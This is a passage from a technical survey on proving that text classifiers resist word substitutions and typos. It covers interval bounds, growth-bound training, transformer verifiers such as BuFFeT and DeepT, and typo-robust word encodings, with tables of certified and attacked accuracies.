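Jia and colleagues could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development reviews when they removed the additional layer or placed the box before it. They also measured the size of the boxes, adjusting for how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary. The layer shrank the box for 78.2 per cent of words that had substitutes after worst-case training, compared with 54.5 per cent after normal training.

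### Results on full-length film reviews

Jia and colleagues trained three kinds of IMDB classifier. The simplest is the averaging design described earlier. Before averaging, the second runs a convolutional network over the words, and the third runs an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the text one word at a time. They trained each kind in three ways: normally, with worst-case training, and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of every training review.

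The evaluation used 1,000 random reviews from the test set. A genetic search with a population of 60 altered texts and 40 rounds per review gave an upper limit on robust accuracy, and interval bounds gave a lower limit. Accuracy figures are percentages.

| Training | Classifier | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | averaging | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| | convolutional | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| | LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 |
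| data augmentation | averaging | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| | convolutional | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| | LSTM | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| worst-case | averaging | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| | convolutional | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 |

The convolutional network with worst-case training has a robust accuracy between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent on these reviews, with eight of the 1,000 undecided. The verifier took 5 seconds for all 1,000 reviews, while the genetic search took more than three hours.

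A better verifier would hardly raise the proven accuracy of the normally trained convolutional network, because the attack left it correct on only 7.9 per cent of the reviews. Data augmentation is harder to judge, because the robust accuracy of the network trained with it could be anywhere between 0.3 and 35.2 per cent.

Worst-case training lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews. The convolutional network labelled 89 per cent of them correctly after normal training and 81 per cent after worst-case training. After worst-case training, it also labelled only 86 per cent of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better training methods or tighter limits might recover some of the loss. A company that expects no manipulation would lose eight correct labels in every hundred for protection it may not need.

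The robustly trained network's remaining failures were milder. It had given the correct label more than 70 per cent confidence before the attack in only 14 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent of the normally trained network's failures. The normally trained network reversed its label on one scathing review when "discovered" replaced "found". Worst-case training also nearly eliminated failures that needed many simultaneous replacements, so successful attacks almost always changed only a couple of words.

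Data augmentation did much better under attack on a collection of short sentence pairs for natural language inference, where the attacker could change only one of the two sentences. A classifier that adds up the word vectors of each sentence scored 68.5 per cent under attack with data augmentation and 75.0 per cent with worst-case training. The gap in certified accuracy was far larger, at 7.7 per cent with data augmentation and 72.7 per cent with worst-case training. Randomly altered copies cover more of the possible versions when the text is short, but training on them does not keep the intervals narrow.

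### Checking verifiable training by exhaustive testing

There is still a gap, however small, between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues closed it by running their small convolutional networks on every allowed version of each text, as they had done to measure the failures that attacks miss. The table compares normal training with training on the worst-case bound, in percentages.

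| Texts and changes allowed | Training | Unaltered | Under HotFlip | Every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | verifiable | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | verifiable | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| | verifiable | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For typos in SST, verifiable training raised robust accuracy from 10.3 to 73.1 per cent, while adversarial training reached only 25.8 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 5.6 points. For synonyms, robust accuracy rose by only 6.7 points over normal training, because the normally trained network already withstood most replacements. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 3.1 points.

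The 73.1 per cent comes from exhaustive testing, so it does not depend on how tight the intervals are. Huang and colleagues report that interval bounds certified a comparable share of the sentences. The bounds also work when so many changes are allowed that exhaustive testing is too slow, and they still certified a sizable number of sentences with up to six changes. The keyboard rule allows only one replacement per letter, so none of the typo certificates covers a typist who hits a different neighbouring key.

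#### Moving synonyms closer together

Interval bounds verify few examples for a normally trained network, partly because the vectors of synonyms can be far apart, which makes the region enclosing them large. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the classifier's GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, in which synonyms lie closer together. The number of verified examples rose by up to 33.2 per cent, with the largest gain for normal training and a budget of one word. Robust accuracy under exhaustive testing also rose, while accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly, so the new vectors changed the classifier's behaviour as well as making it easier to verify.

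The gain might be smaller with synonyms from another source. PPDB supplied both the synonyms in the test and some of the word pairs for counter-fitting, so counter-fitting had probably already moved the vectors of many test synonyms closer together.

### Why the intervals widen in deep and recurrent networks

Each layer passes on a separate interval for each output and loses the connections between them, so the bounds can loosen quickly with depth. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes s = x + y and d = x − y, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which equal x and y. But the intervals for s and d allow both to be 2 at once, so the computed interval for x runs from −2 to 2, twice as wide as the original. After ten such pairs of layers, it would be 1,024 times as wide.

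The layers of real networks rarely cancel each other so exactly, and worst-case training discourages weights that widen the intervals. However, Huang and colleagues tested networks with only a few layers, and they expect the bounds to be looser in deeper networks.

Even a one-layer LSTM has a related problem, because it applies its layer again for every word. It carries a memory vector through the text. At each word it multiplies the old memory by one set of numbers between 0 and 1, called a gate, and adds new information multiplied by another gate. The words affect both the memory and the gates, so the verifier must multiply intervals. If a memory value lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its gate between 0.8 and 1.0, the product lies between 0.72 and 1.1, an interval nearly twice as wide. The verifier repeats this step for every word, and a review can be hundreds of words long.

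This probably explains part of the LSTM's lower certified accuracy on IMDB, 63.0 per cent compared with 74.2 for the convolutional network, but it can't explain all of it. The attack also made the LSTM misclassify more reviews, and its 64.7 per cent accuracy under attack is an upper limit on what any verifier could certify.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether a verifiable LSTM could retain information over several steps. The LSTM had to determine whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It achieved 100 per cent certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but this required a larger network and a long period of ordinary training first. The result proves that recurrent networks can be certified, but because the training sequences had at most ten words, it provides little evidence about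 reviews of several hundred words.

### Growth-bound methods

A network can also be robust because its outputs change slowly. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, place limits on the rate of change instead of on the values. Let Fᵢ be output i of the network or of one of its layers, and xⱼ input number j. The partial derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes. A Growth Bound Matrix M satisfies

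|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input in the permitted range

It follows that replacing x with x′ changes the output by a limited amount:

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|

This inequality is correct and could support a certificate. For the toy classifier, it implies that "amusing" can lower the margin by at most 0.4 and "movie" by at most 0.5, the same amounts as the gradient gave earlier. The original margin is 0.7, so the lower bound with both swaps is −0.2, which is again exact.

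However, the inequality ignores the direction of a change and treats every change as harmful. In the three-word example, moving from (1.0, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.5) increases the first coordinate by 0.2, which raises the score, and the second by 0.3, which lowers it. The score falls by only 0.1, but the inequality allows for a fall of 0.5. The lower limit is therefore −0.2, so the robust word is not certified, as with the box.

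#### A certificate or a training penalty

Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix's entries to the training loss to penalise networks whose outputs respond strongly to their inputs. The penalty doesn't require a list of synonyms. On IMDB, a round of training for a bidirectional LSTM took 25 seconds with the penalty, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds with interval bounds.

Certifying a review would require a matrix that covers the whole path from the word vectors to the final scores. One would then work out how far each word's permitted substitutes can move its vector, add up the possible effects and check that the total is smaller than the margin. Bouri and Saoud do not report such a calculation. For the LSTM, they compute the matrix only for the last step in each direction, which receives one word and a memory of all the others. Bounding that step alone does not limit how much the output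 can change when someone replaces a word in the middle of a review.

The paper's results are accuracies under attack, which are only upper limits on robust accuracy. Its introduction claims 84.3 per cent "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bounds, but those figures match the results for the particle-swarm attack on the LSTM network, where the growth-bound version scored 84.3 and the interval-trained version 67.6.

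The figures are still useful as attack results. On IMDB, the convolutional network with the growth-bound penalty scored 90.2 per cent on unaltered reviews, compared with 81.7 for the interval-trained one. Under PWWS, a greedy attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, the two scored 76.3 and 75.9, a negligible difference on 1,000 reviews. The penalty may give similar protection without losing accuracy on unaltered reviews. Alternatively, it may only make the network harder to attack, as adversarial training did for typos in SST.

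#### Adding the second derivative

S-GBT (2026), from Bouri and colleagues, also limits how quickly the rates of change themselves vary. It bounds every second derivative of the outputs by a number Tᵢⱼₖ and penalises the sum of these numbers along with the earlier matrix. The corresponding guarantee is

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

where δ = x′ − x. The first sum is already a valid limit by itself. The second is never negative, so for the same network the new limit is at least as wide as the old one and can't certify any additional text. Training with the new penalty could still produce a network with a smaller M.

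The second derivatives would be more useful if the first sum used the actual rates of change at the original text instead of their largest values anywhere. This would keep the direction of each change and might give a tighter limit, but it requires a smooth network. The convolutional network in the experiments uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several numbers, so its rate of change jumps whenever a different number becomes the largest. Bouri and colleagues note that second derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a network that combines ReLU with max pooling, so their penalty has little effect there.

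The published results are again accuracies under attack, although the paper describes the 90.7 per cent on Yahoo! Answers (a collection of questions on ten topics) as certified. Unlike the earlier results, they are percentages of texts that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Bouri and colleagues attack 1,000 such texts, so a network with 63.3 per cent accuracy on unaltered text can score 90.7 per cent under attack. The rows for the older methods are identical to those of Bouri and Saoud, who describe their 1,000 texts only as a random sample from the test set.

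Multiplying the S-GBT score by accuracy on unaltered text gives an estimate for all texts. The table gives these estimates for the particle-swarm attack as percentages.

| Network and texts | Growth Bound Matrix, under attack | S-GBT, unaltered | S-GBT, under attack as published | S-GBT, estimate for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 84.3 | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 84.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
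| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3 | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6 | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

If the older figures count every sampled text, the reported 23.4-point improvement for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers becomes a loss of about 10 points, and S-GBT does worse than the simpler penalty in all four cases.

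## Proof for transformer classifiers

BERT and the large language models now used as classifiers are transformers, and interval bounds work badly on them. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained small transformers on Yelp and SST and measured how far one word's embedding could move before a verifier could no longer certify the label. With interval bounds, the certified distance on Yelp averaged 0.0003 for a one-layer network and 0.0000000007 for a three-layer one. With the linear bounds the paper introduced, it averaged 0.483 for one layer and 0.072 for three.

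### Why attention is hard to bound

In a transformer layer, every token's vector produces three new vectors, called its query, key and value. To update token i, the layer compares its query with the key of every token j, turns the results into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values:

score_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

output_i = Σⱼ weight_ij vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. This operation is called self-attention, and a layer usually has several "heads" that perform it in parallel with different constants.

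Attention can multiply two uncertain numbers together, whereas most steps in the simpler networks multiply an uncertain number by a constant fixed in training. For example, replacing "funny" with "amusing" in "very funny film" changes both the query and the key of the second token, which the layer multiplies together. The layer then multiplies the resulting uncertain weights by values that are also uncertain.

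The change also spreads to other positions. The updated vector for "very" includes a share of the second token's value, so it depends on whether the review contains "funny" or "amusing". Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that changing one token alters every position from the second layer onwards. A verifier for a deeper transformer therefore has to handle uncertainty at every position, even if the attacker may replace only one word.

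### Planes above and below a product

Instead of an interval for each number, Shi and colleagues keep two linear functions, one that is never above the true value and one that is never below it. Linear functions preserve some of the connections that intervals lose. For a product QK, with Q between q_L and q_U and K between k_L and k_U, the upper function comes from the fact that (Q − q_L)(k_U − K) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

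QK ≤ k_U Q + q_L K − q_L k_U

and a similar argument gives the lower function, k_L Q + q_L K − q_L k_L. Each is a plane when plotted over Q and K.

If Q lies between 0 and 2 and K between 1 and 3, the upper plane is 3Q. Starting from (q_U − Q)(K − k_L) instead gives a second valid upper plane, Q + 2K − 2.

| Q | K | Product QK | 3Q | Q + 2K − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
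| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first plane is exact when Q is 0 and too high by 4 when Q is 2 and K is 1. The second plane is exact when Q is 2 and K is 1 and too high by 4 when Q is 0 and K is 3. Both are too high by 1 on average over the whole range. Shi and colleagues proved that no single plane has a smaller average error, and their verifier always uses the first.

Softmax needs more steps. The verifier bounds the exponential function between two straight lines, adds the results, bounds the reciprocal of the sum the same way, and treats the division as another product.

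The verifier then has to carry the linear functions through the network. It can work forwards, expressing each new quantity directly in terms of the altered word's embedding, or backwards, starting from a later quantity and substituting the bounds of one earlier layer at a time. The backward method gives tighter bounds but is slow, because every position in an attention layer depends on every other. Shi and colleagues work forwards through attention and backwards through the rest. On a reduced Yelp model, the forward method alone certified a distance of 0.599 in 12 seconds, the backward method 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combination 0.946 in 26 seconds.

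### Blending the two planes

The best plane depends on how the network uses the product. Suppose the margin in the example is 2Q + K − QK. Its minimum is 1, so the classifier is robust. Separate intervals for 2Q + K and QK give a lower limit of 1 − 6 = −5. The first plane gives K − Q and the second gives Q − K + 2. Both can be as low as −1, so neither plane is enough for a certificate. The average of the two planes is 2Q + K − 1, and subtracting it from 2Q + K leaves exactly 1, which certifies robustness.

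The verifier BuFFeT, from Liu and colleagues, searches for such blends. At any point the lower of the two upper planes is the better limit, but taking the lower one everywhere gives a bent surface, and following both pieces of every product through the network would take exponentially long. Liu and colleagues write the bent surface with ReLU. If A and B are the two planes, then

min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B)

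ReLU(z) is never less than αz for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing it with αz therefore gives a flat surface that is still a valid upper limit:

(1 − α)A + αB

Setting α = 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues use, and α = ½ gives the average that worked in the example. The lower planes blend in the same way.

BuFFeT has two ways to choose α. The quick one uses the range of A − B to pick whichever plane would give the smaller error. In the example, A − B runs from −4 to 4, so the planes tie. The formula that Liu and colleagues print gives a tie for every product, because both ends of the range equal the width of Q's interval times the width of K's, apart from the sign. Their program must break the tie somehow or use tighter limits, since its results differ from those of the older method.

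The slower way adjusts all the α values in the network at once to raise the lower bound on the margin, using Adam, an algorithm normally used to train networks. The search can stop as soon as the bound is positive. Because any choice of α values gives a valid bound, a poor search can miss a certificate but never produces a false one.

#### How much the blend gains

Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. Each set of five included transformers with one, two, three and six layers and a version of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. Each classifier had 140 verification tasks, for a total of 1,400. Each task was to find the largest ε for which the verifier could certify that the label would not change when one word's vector moved by up to ε in L1 distance (p = 1), the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates.

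With one layer, the new method and that of Shi and colleagues certified similar distances, but the new method's advantage grew with depth. In the best cases, the optimised version certified distances 3.6 times as large as the older method's for six-layer networks and about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. For the quick rule, the best figure for six layers was 1.8 times. The optimised version did worse than the older method on only one task, but it was far slower. The table gives average times in seconds for the SST classifiers.

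| Classifier | Shi and colleagues | Quick rule | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

The largest gains are not typical. In a smaller test with a fixed ε on the three-layer SST classifier, optimising the blend improved the lower bound on the margin by only 0.46 per cent on average. Other researchers' tighter treatment of softmax improved it by 1.18 per cent, and combining the two improved it by 1.61 per cent.

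Huang, Wei and colleagues arrived at the same blend independently of ReLU, by noticing that any weighted average of the two planes has the same average error as either one. They tested it on networks of up to three layers, using 60 combinations of sentence and word position from Yelp and 50 from SST. The average certified distance was 0.3 to 10 per cent larger than with the method of Shi and colleagues. For a three-layer network, checking one distance took up to 100 seconds instead of 21. Both sets of results are consistent with a modest gain for shallow networks that grows with depth, though neither study tests more than six layers.

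### From a ball around a word to its synonyms

These certificates cover a ball of vectors around the original word. They apply to synonym substitution in a review only if the synonyms' vectors are in the ball and the attacker changes no more positions than the proof covers.

The toy classifier shows how both conditions can fail. Its margin for "very funny film" is 0.7, and moving one word's vector by (s, t) changes the margin by (2/3)s − t. The largest certified distance depends on how we measure distance.

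| Distance measure | Certified for one word | "funny" to "amusing" | "film" to "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coordinate changes (p = 1) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Straight line (p = 2) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Largest coordinate change (p = ∞) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With p = 1, a certificate for any distance just below 0.70 covers both synonyms. With the other two measures, "amusing" lies outside the ball.

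Even the first certificate does not cover "very amusing movie", which the classifier gets wrong. Both synonyms are inside their balls, but the proof holds only when a single word moves. If two words move at once, each can reduce the margin, which halves the certified distances. The smaller balls contain neither synonym.

Real transformers behave similarly. When Shi and colleagues let two words move instead of one, the certified straight-line distance for three-layer networks fell from 0.072 to 0.035 on Yelp and from 0.173 to 0.083 on SST. The two-word tests also used shorter sentences, so the comparison is not exact. Huang, Wei and colleagues left out experiments with more than three altered positions because the certified distances would have been too small to compare methods.

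#### How many words the balls contain

No one appears to have published a count of the synonyms inside these classifiers' certified balls. Liu and colleagues concede that a ball may contain few meaningful words but do not measure how many. They suggest combining their verifier with regions built around meaningful words, which is a way to reduce the embedding gap.

Shi and colleagues came closest to a measurement with a check on ten sentences per classifier. At each position in a sentence, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the label. The table compares the average of these distances with the average certified distance, both straight-line distances.

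| Texts | Layers | Certified distance | Nearest word that changes the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

For the three-layer Yelp classifier, the certified ball typically reaches only 7 per cent of the way to the nearest harmful word. Any synonym in the remaining 93 per cent is safe as a single replacement, but the certificate does not cover it. Part of the gap may exist because the classifier really does fail at vectors that correspond to no word, and part exists because the bounds are loose. These figures are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

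The balls are also smallest around words that carry strong sentiment, where synonyms matter most. Shi and colleagues ranked the words in 100 SST sentences by the one-layer classifier's certified distances and compared the ranking with human sentiment ratings. On average, the word with the smallest ball was 0.57 points from neutral, on a scale with a maximum of 2, while the word with the largest ball was 0.01 points from neutral. In Yelp reviews, the smallest balls were around words such as "terrible", "great" and "perfect".

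For a single replacement, testing every case is easier and gives a stronger proof. If each word in a 32-word sentence has eight synonyms, the sentence has 256 versions with one word replaced, and running the classifier on all of them shows exactly whether any replacement changes its prediction. The optimised version of BuFFeT took an average of 16 minutes per task on the six-layer SST classifier, and its result may not cover the synonyms at all. A proof about a ball makes more sense for inputs that can vary continuously, such as sound or images, which Liu and colleagues mention as a reason for keeping the method general.

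Word pieces add another difficulty, because moving the vector of a one-token word cannot produce a two-token synonym. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that balls around embedding vectors capture substitutions but not insertions, deletions or swaps.

### Zonotopes and synonym sets

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) tested a verifier called DeepT on balls and directly on synonym sets. DeepT represents the possible vectors with zonotopes, which are flat-sided shapes that look the same when reflected through their centre. A zonotope contains the points reached by starting at the centre and moving along each of several directions, called generators, by any amount between −1 and 1 (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026).

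A zonotope containing the words "film" (0.3, 0.3) and "movie" (0.0, 0.6) could have its centre at (0.15, 0.45) and one generator, (0.15, −0.15). Adding the generator to the centre gives "film", and subtracting it gives "movie". This zonotope is the line segment between the two words, whereas the smallest axis-aligned box around them is a square.

Zonotopes record which values depend on the same sources of uncertainty. In the earlier example of a network that computes x + y and x − y and then recovers x, the interval for x doubled in width. If x = e₁ and y = e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each lie between −1 and 1, a zonotope stores the two results as e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Half their sum is e₁, so x keeps its original bounds.

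Products still need an approximation. Write the ranges from the plane example as Q = 1 + e₁ and K = 2 + e₂. Then

QK = 2 + 2e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

The last term is not linear, so a simple rule replaces it with a new symbol, e₃, which also lies between −1 and 1. This discards e₃'s dependence on the other two symbols, so the lower bound on the product is −2, although the product is never below 0. But the margin 2Q + K − QK becomes 2 − e₃, which is at least 1. That is the exact minimum, and the zonotope gives it without a search for a blend.

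Every such product adds a symbol, and a transformer computes many products. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that verifiers limit the number of these symbols, called generators, to stay fast, sometimes by removing a few as they run. The shape must still account for the removed generators, which loosens the bounds.

An ordinary zonotope also fits a round ball badly, because each of its symbols varies independently. Bonaert and colleagues therefore introduced the multi-norm zonotope, which includes symbols with a limit on their total size. It can represent balls with p = 1 or p = 2 without first enclosing them in a box.

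They report certified distances averaging 28 times those of the best earlier method. However, Huang, Wei and colleagues write that DeepT is faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not certify more. The two claims may concern different versions of the older method. The code repository *DeepT* lists the combined forward and backward version as a comparison, and that version could certify smaller distances than the fully backward one in deeper networks. The main experiments on BuFFeT also use the combined version as their baseline, so they do not show whether BuFFeT or DeepT certifies more.

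The synonym experiments are more relevant to the classification of reviews. Bonaert and colleagues say they were the first to certify transformers on long sequences in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. They describe the success rate as high and estimate that exhaustive testing would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. That ratio suggests perturbation sets far smaller than the 10³¹ versions of a typical IMDB review, which are too many to test exhaustively.

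### Exact answers for small transformers

All of these verifiers are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify a classifier that is robust. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, built a complete verifier by changing the transformer. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which also produces weights that add up to one but is piecewise linear and can set small weights to exactly zero. For scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0.

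A solver can represent piecewise-linear functions exactly, using binary variables to indicate which linear piece applies, and can represent products as quadratic equations. It then searches for the smallest input change that alters the output label. Given enough time, it either finds that change or proves that none exists within the permitted distance.

The network had one layer and about 1,600 neurons and was designed to warn drivers when a car was about to leave its lane. Its input was ten time steps of 14 measurements each, such as speed and distance to the lane centre. Only the last time step could change. Even so, the problem had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. On five test cases, the plain solver averaged 39 minutes and sometimes reached its one-hour limit. Tighter starting intervals and a search that began with small changes reduced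 the average to under four minutes.

Liao and colleagues also compared the transformer with a conventional network of similar size. They tested five networks of each kind on 20 inputs per network. The conventional networks were robust on all 100 inputs and the transformers on 69, although the transformers were generally more accurate. Because the method is exact, loose bounds cannot explain this difference. The experiment used only driving data, so the difference may not hold for language.

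#### Lists of words can be easier than boxes

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the main difficulty within a single attention head is the product of the query and the keys, rather than the softmax. When both the query and the keys vary in boxes, this product makes the problem NP-hard, even with two tokens. The paper also shows that the exact worst case can be computed efficiently if each position instead has a list of permitted words.

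To see why, fix one of the permitted words at the query position. The head's output in the direction of interest is a weighted average of values vⱼ with softmax scores sⱼ. It can reach some level λ only if

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

With the query fixed, each term depends only on the word at one position, so we can pick the word with the largest term at each position separately. We then repeat this for other values of λ and other query words. For twenty positions with five words each, one value of λ requires computing roughly 500 terms instead of checking 95 trillion combinations.

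This does not solve the problem for a whole classifier. After the first layer, the vector at each position depends on words elsewhere in the text, so each position no longer has a short, independent list.

Ataei also developed an approximate method for balls and boxes and tested it on every head of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with twelve layers of twelve heads. When the query was fixed, so that exact answers were available for comparison, the method's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than standard linear bounds. Ataei bounded each head separately, with its own altered input, and did not certify GPT-2's output.

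### How large a transformer can be verified

The largest text classifiers in the bound-propagation studies described here are the six-layer networks and TinyBERT. *DeepT* also includes a six-layer example, and running all its experiments requires a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Other researchers may have certified larger models.

The six-layer networks of Liu and colleagues have hidden vectors of 512 numbers. These dimensions imply about 9 million parameters in the layers, not counting the embeddings. The twelve layers of standard BERT have about 85 million, and the Llama 3 model that Formento and colleagues attacked has 8 billion in total. Shi and colleagues left BERT out in 2020 because it was too hard to verify tightly. Huang, Wei and colleagues stopped at three layers in 2026, citing the limits of current techniques and of their hardware.

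The verified networks also differ slightly from ordinary ones. Transformers normally divide each vector by a measure of how much its numbers vary, and this division is hard to bound. Shi et al. and Liu et al. both removed it from the small transformers they trained. Shi et al. report that accuracy on unaltered text stayed comparable, but a certificate for the modified network does not apply to a standard one.

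Exhaustive testing has no such limit on model size, because it only has to run the classifier. Yang and colleagues used it to obtain deterministic proofs for full-sized BERT on many IMDB reviews with up to three words replaced. For a few replacements from a short list, exhaustive testing has therefore verified a much larger transformer than bound propagation has handled in these studies. Bound propagation becomes necessary when many words can change at once, and the published evidence for transformers in that setting is still mostly about small networks.

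## Proof for spelling errors, including inserted and deleted characters

The proofs so far compare texts of equal length, because the attacker only replaces words or characters or moves their vectors. But typists also add and omit letters. If a reviewer types "fuunny film" instead of "funny film", every character after the first "u" moves one place to the right. The third position then holds "u" instead of "n", the sixth holds "y" instead of a space, and the text has eleven characters instead of ten.

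Interval bound propagation assigns an interval to each number in a fixed-length vector, so it cannot represent an insertion that lengthens a text from ten characters to eleven. Padding the shorter text with blanks would make the lengths equal, but an insertion near the start would still change the character at nearly every position.

### Why the box contains every text

Replacements are also a problem if any character may replace any other. The limits for each coordinate of the embedding are then its smallest and largest values across the alphabet. These limits are the same at every position, so the box contains the vectors of all texts of the same length as the original, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out. For example, the box around "good film" also contains "poor film" and "dull film", and no useful classifier gives all three the same label.

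As with word replacement, an edit budget does not shrink the box. The stretched region that Huang and colleagues used for keyboard typos accounts for the budget, but it requires each replacement to affect a separate part of the text's vector. An insertion moves everything after it, so the effects of two edits no longer add up. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the method to insertions and deletions for a budget of one edit. They run every version with one edit through the network up to the layer that sums the outputs from all positions. That sum has the same number of entries for a text of any length, so they can put a box around the results. The calculation takes about as long as exhaustive testing and gives a less exact answer.

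### One code for a word and its typos

Robust Encodings, a method by Jones and colleagues, replaces each word with a code before passing the text to BERT or any other model. If a word and all its typos have the same code, mistyping the word does not change the model's input.

The typo rule allows one edit in every word. The attacker may insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two adjacent letters, but must leave the first and last letters alone. "Flim" is therefore an allowed typo of "film", but "ilm" is not. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has

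78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320

versions, where the four factors are the numbers of allowed forms of each word. An average SST-2 review has about 10⁹⁷. But each code depends on one word only, so looking up 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 forms reveals every code that can occur in the sentence. It remains to run BERT on each combination of codes.

For 66 per cent of SST-2 reviews there is only one combination, so a single run proves whether BERT withstands all the typos. Only 0.009 per cent of test examples have more than 10,000 combinations. Jones and colleagues count these as failures without testing them, which can only lower the reported robust accuracy.

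#### Stability and fidelity

A code that covers many words makes typos harmless but hides differences that the classifier needs. Jones and colleagues measure both effects. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w in ordinary text and n(w) the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. Then

stability = − Σ ρ(w) n(w)

fidelity = − Σ ρ(w) ‖v_w − μ_w‖²

Here v_w is a vector with a one in word w's position and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over all words that share w's code. Fidelity is highest when every word has its own code and falls most when two frequent words share one.

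The program starts with a separate code for each of 100,000 words. It repeatedly merges the two groups of words whose merger most increases γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability, and stops when no merger increases it. Jones and colleagues chose γ = 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2 development data.

In the earlier example of "at", "abet" and "about", "abet" shares a typo with each of the other two words, and the shared typo takes the code of the more frequent word. Suppose that "at" makes up 5 per cent of all words, "about" 2 per cent and "abet" 0.01 per cent. At first, "abet" and its typos can receive three codes. Merging "abet" with "at" reduces this to two. Higher stability adds 0.00007 to the combined score and lower fidelity subtracts 0.00006, so the program merges them. Adding "about" to the group would add another 0.00007 but subtract about 0.0086, so "at" and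 "about" keep separate codes. Only typos of the rare word "abet" can still change the model's input.

#### What the codes cost

Jones and colleagues compared their codes with three other systems on SST-2 and five sentence-pair tasks. They used a limited search to attack the other systems because computing those systems' exact robust accuracy would take too long. The figures are percentages of texts classified correctly.

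| System | SST-2, unaltered | SST-2, under attack | SST-2, every version | Six tasks, unaltered | Six tasks, every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 8.7 | unknown | 86.2 | unknown |
| BERT trained with random typos | 92.2 | 17.1 | unknown | 83.1 | unknown |
| Spelling corrector and BERT | 89.6 | 53.2 | unknown | 78.2 | unknown |
| Codes with maximum stability | 80.6 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
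| Codes with γ = 0.3 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

With the balanced codes, the classifier labels 80.7 per cent of SST-2 reviews correctly under every combination of typos. However, its accuracy on unaltered reviews drops by nearly eleven percentage points, which is a poor trade-off for a company whose customers misspell about two words in a hundred. The loss is larger on one collection of natural language inference questions, where accuracy on unaltered text falls from 84.6 to 69.1 per cent.

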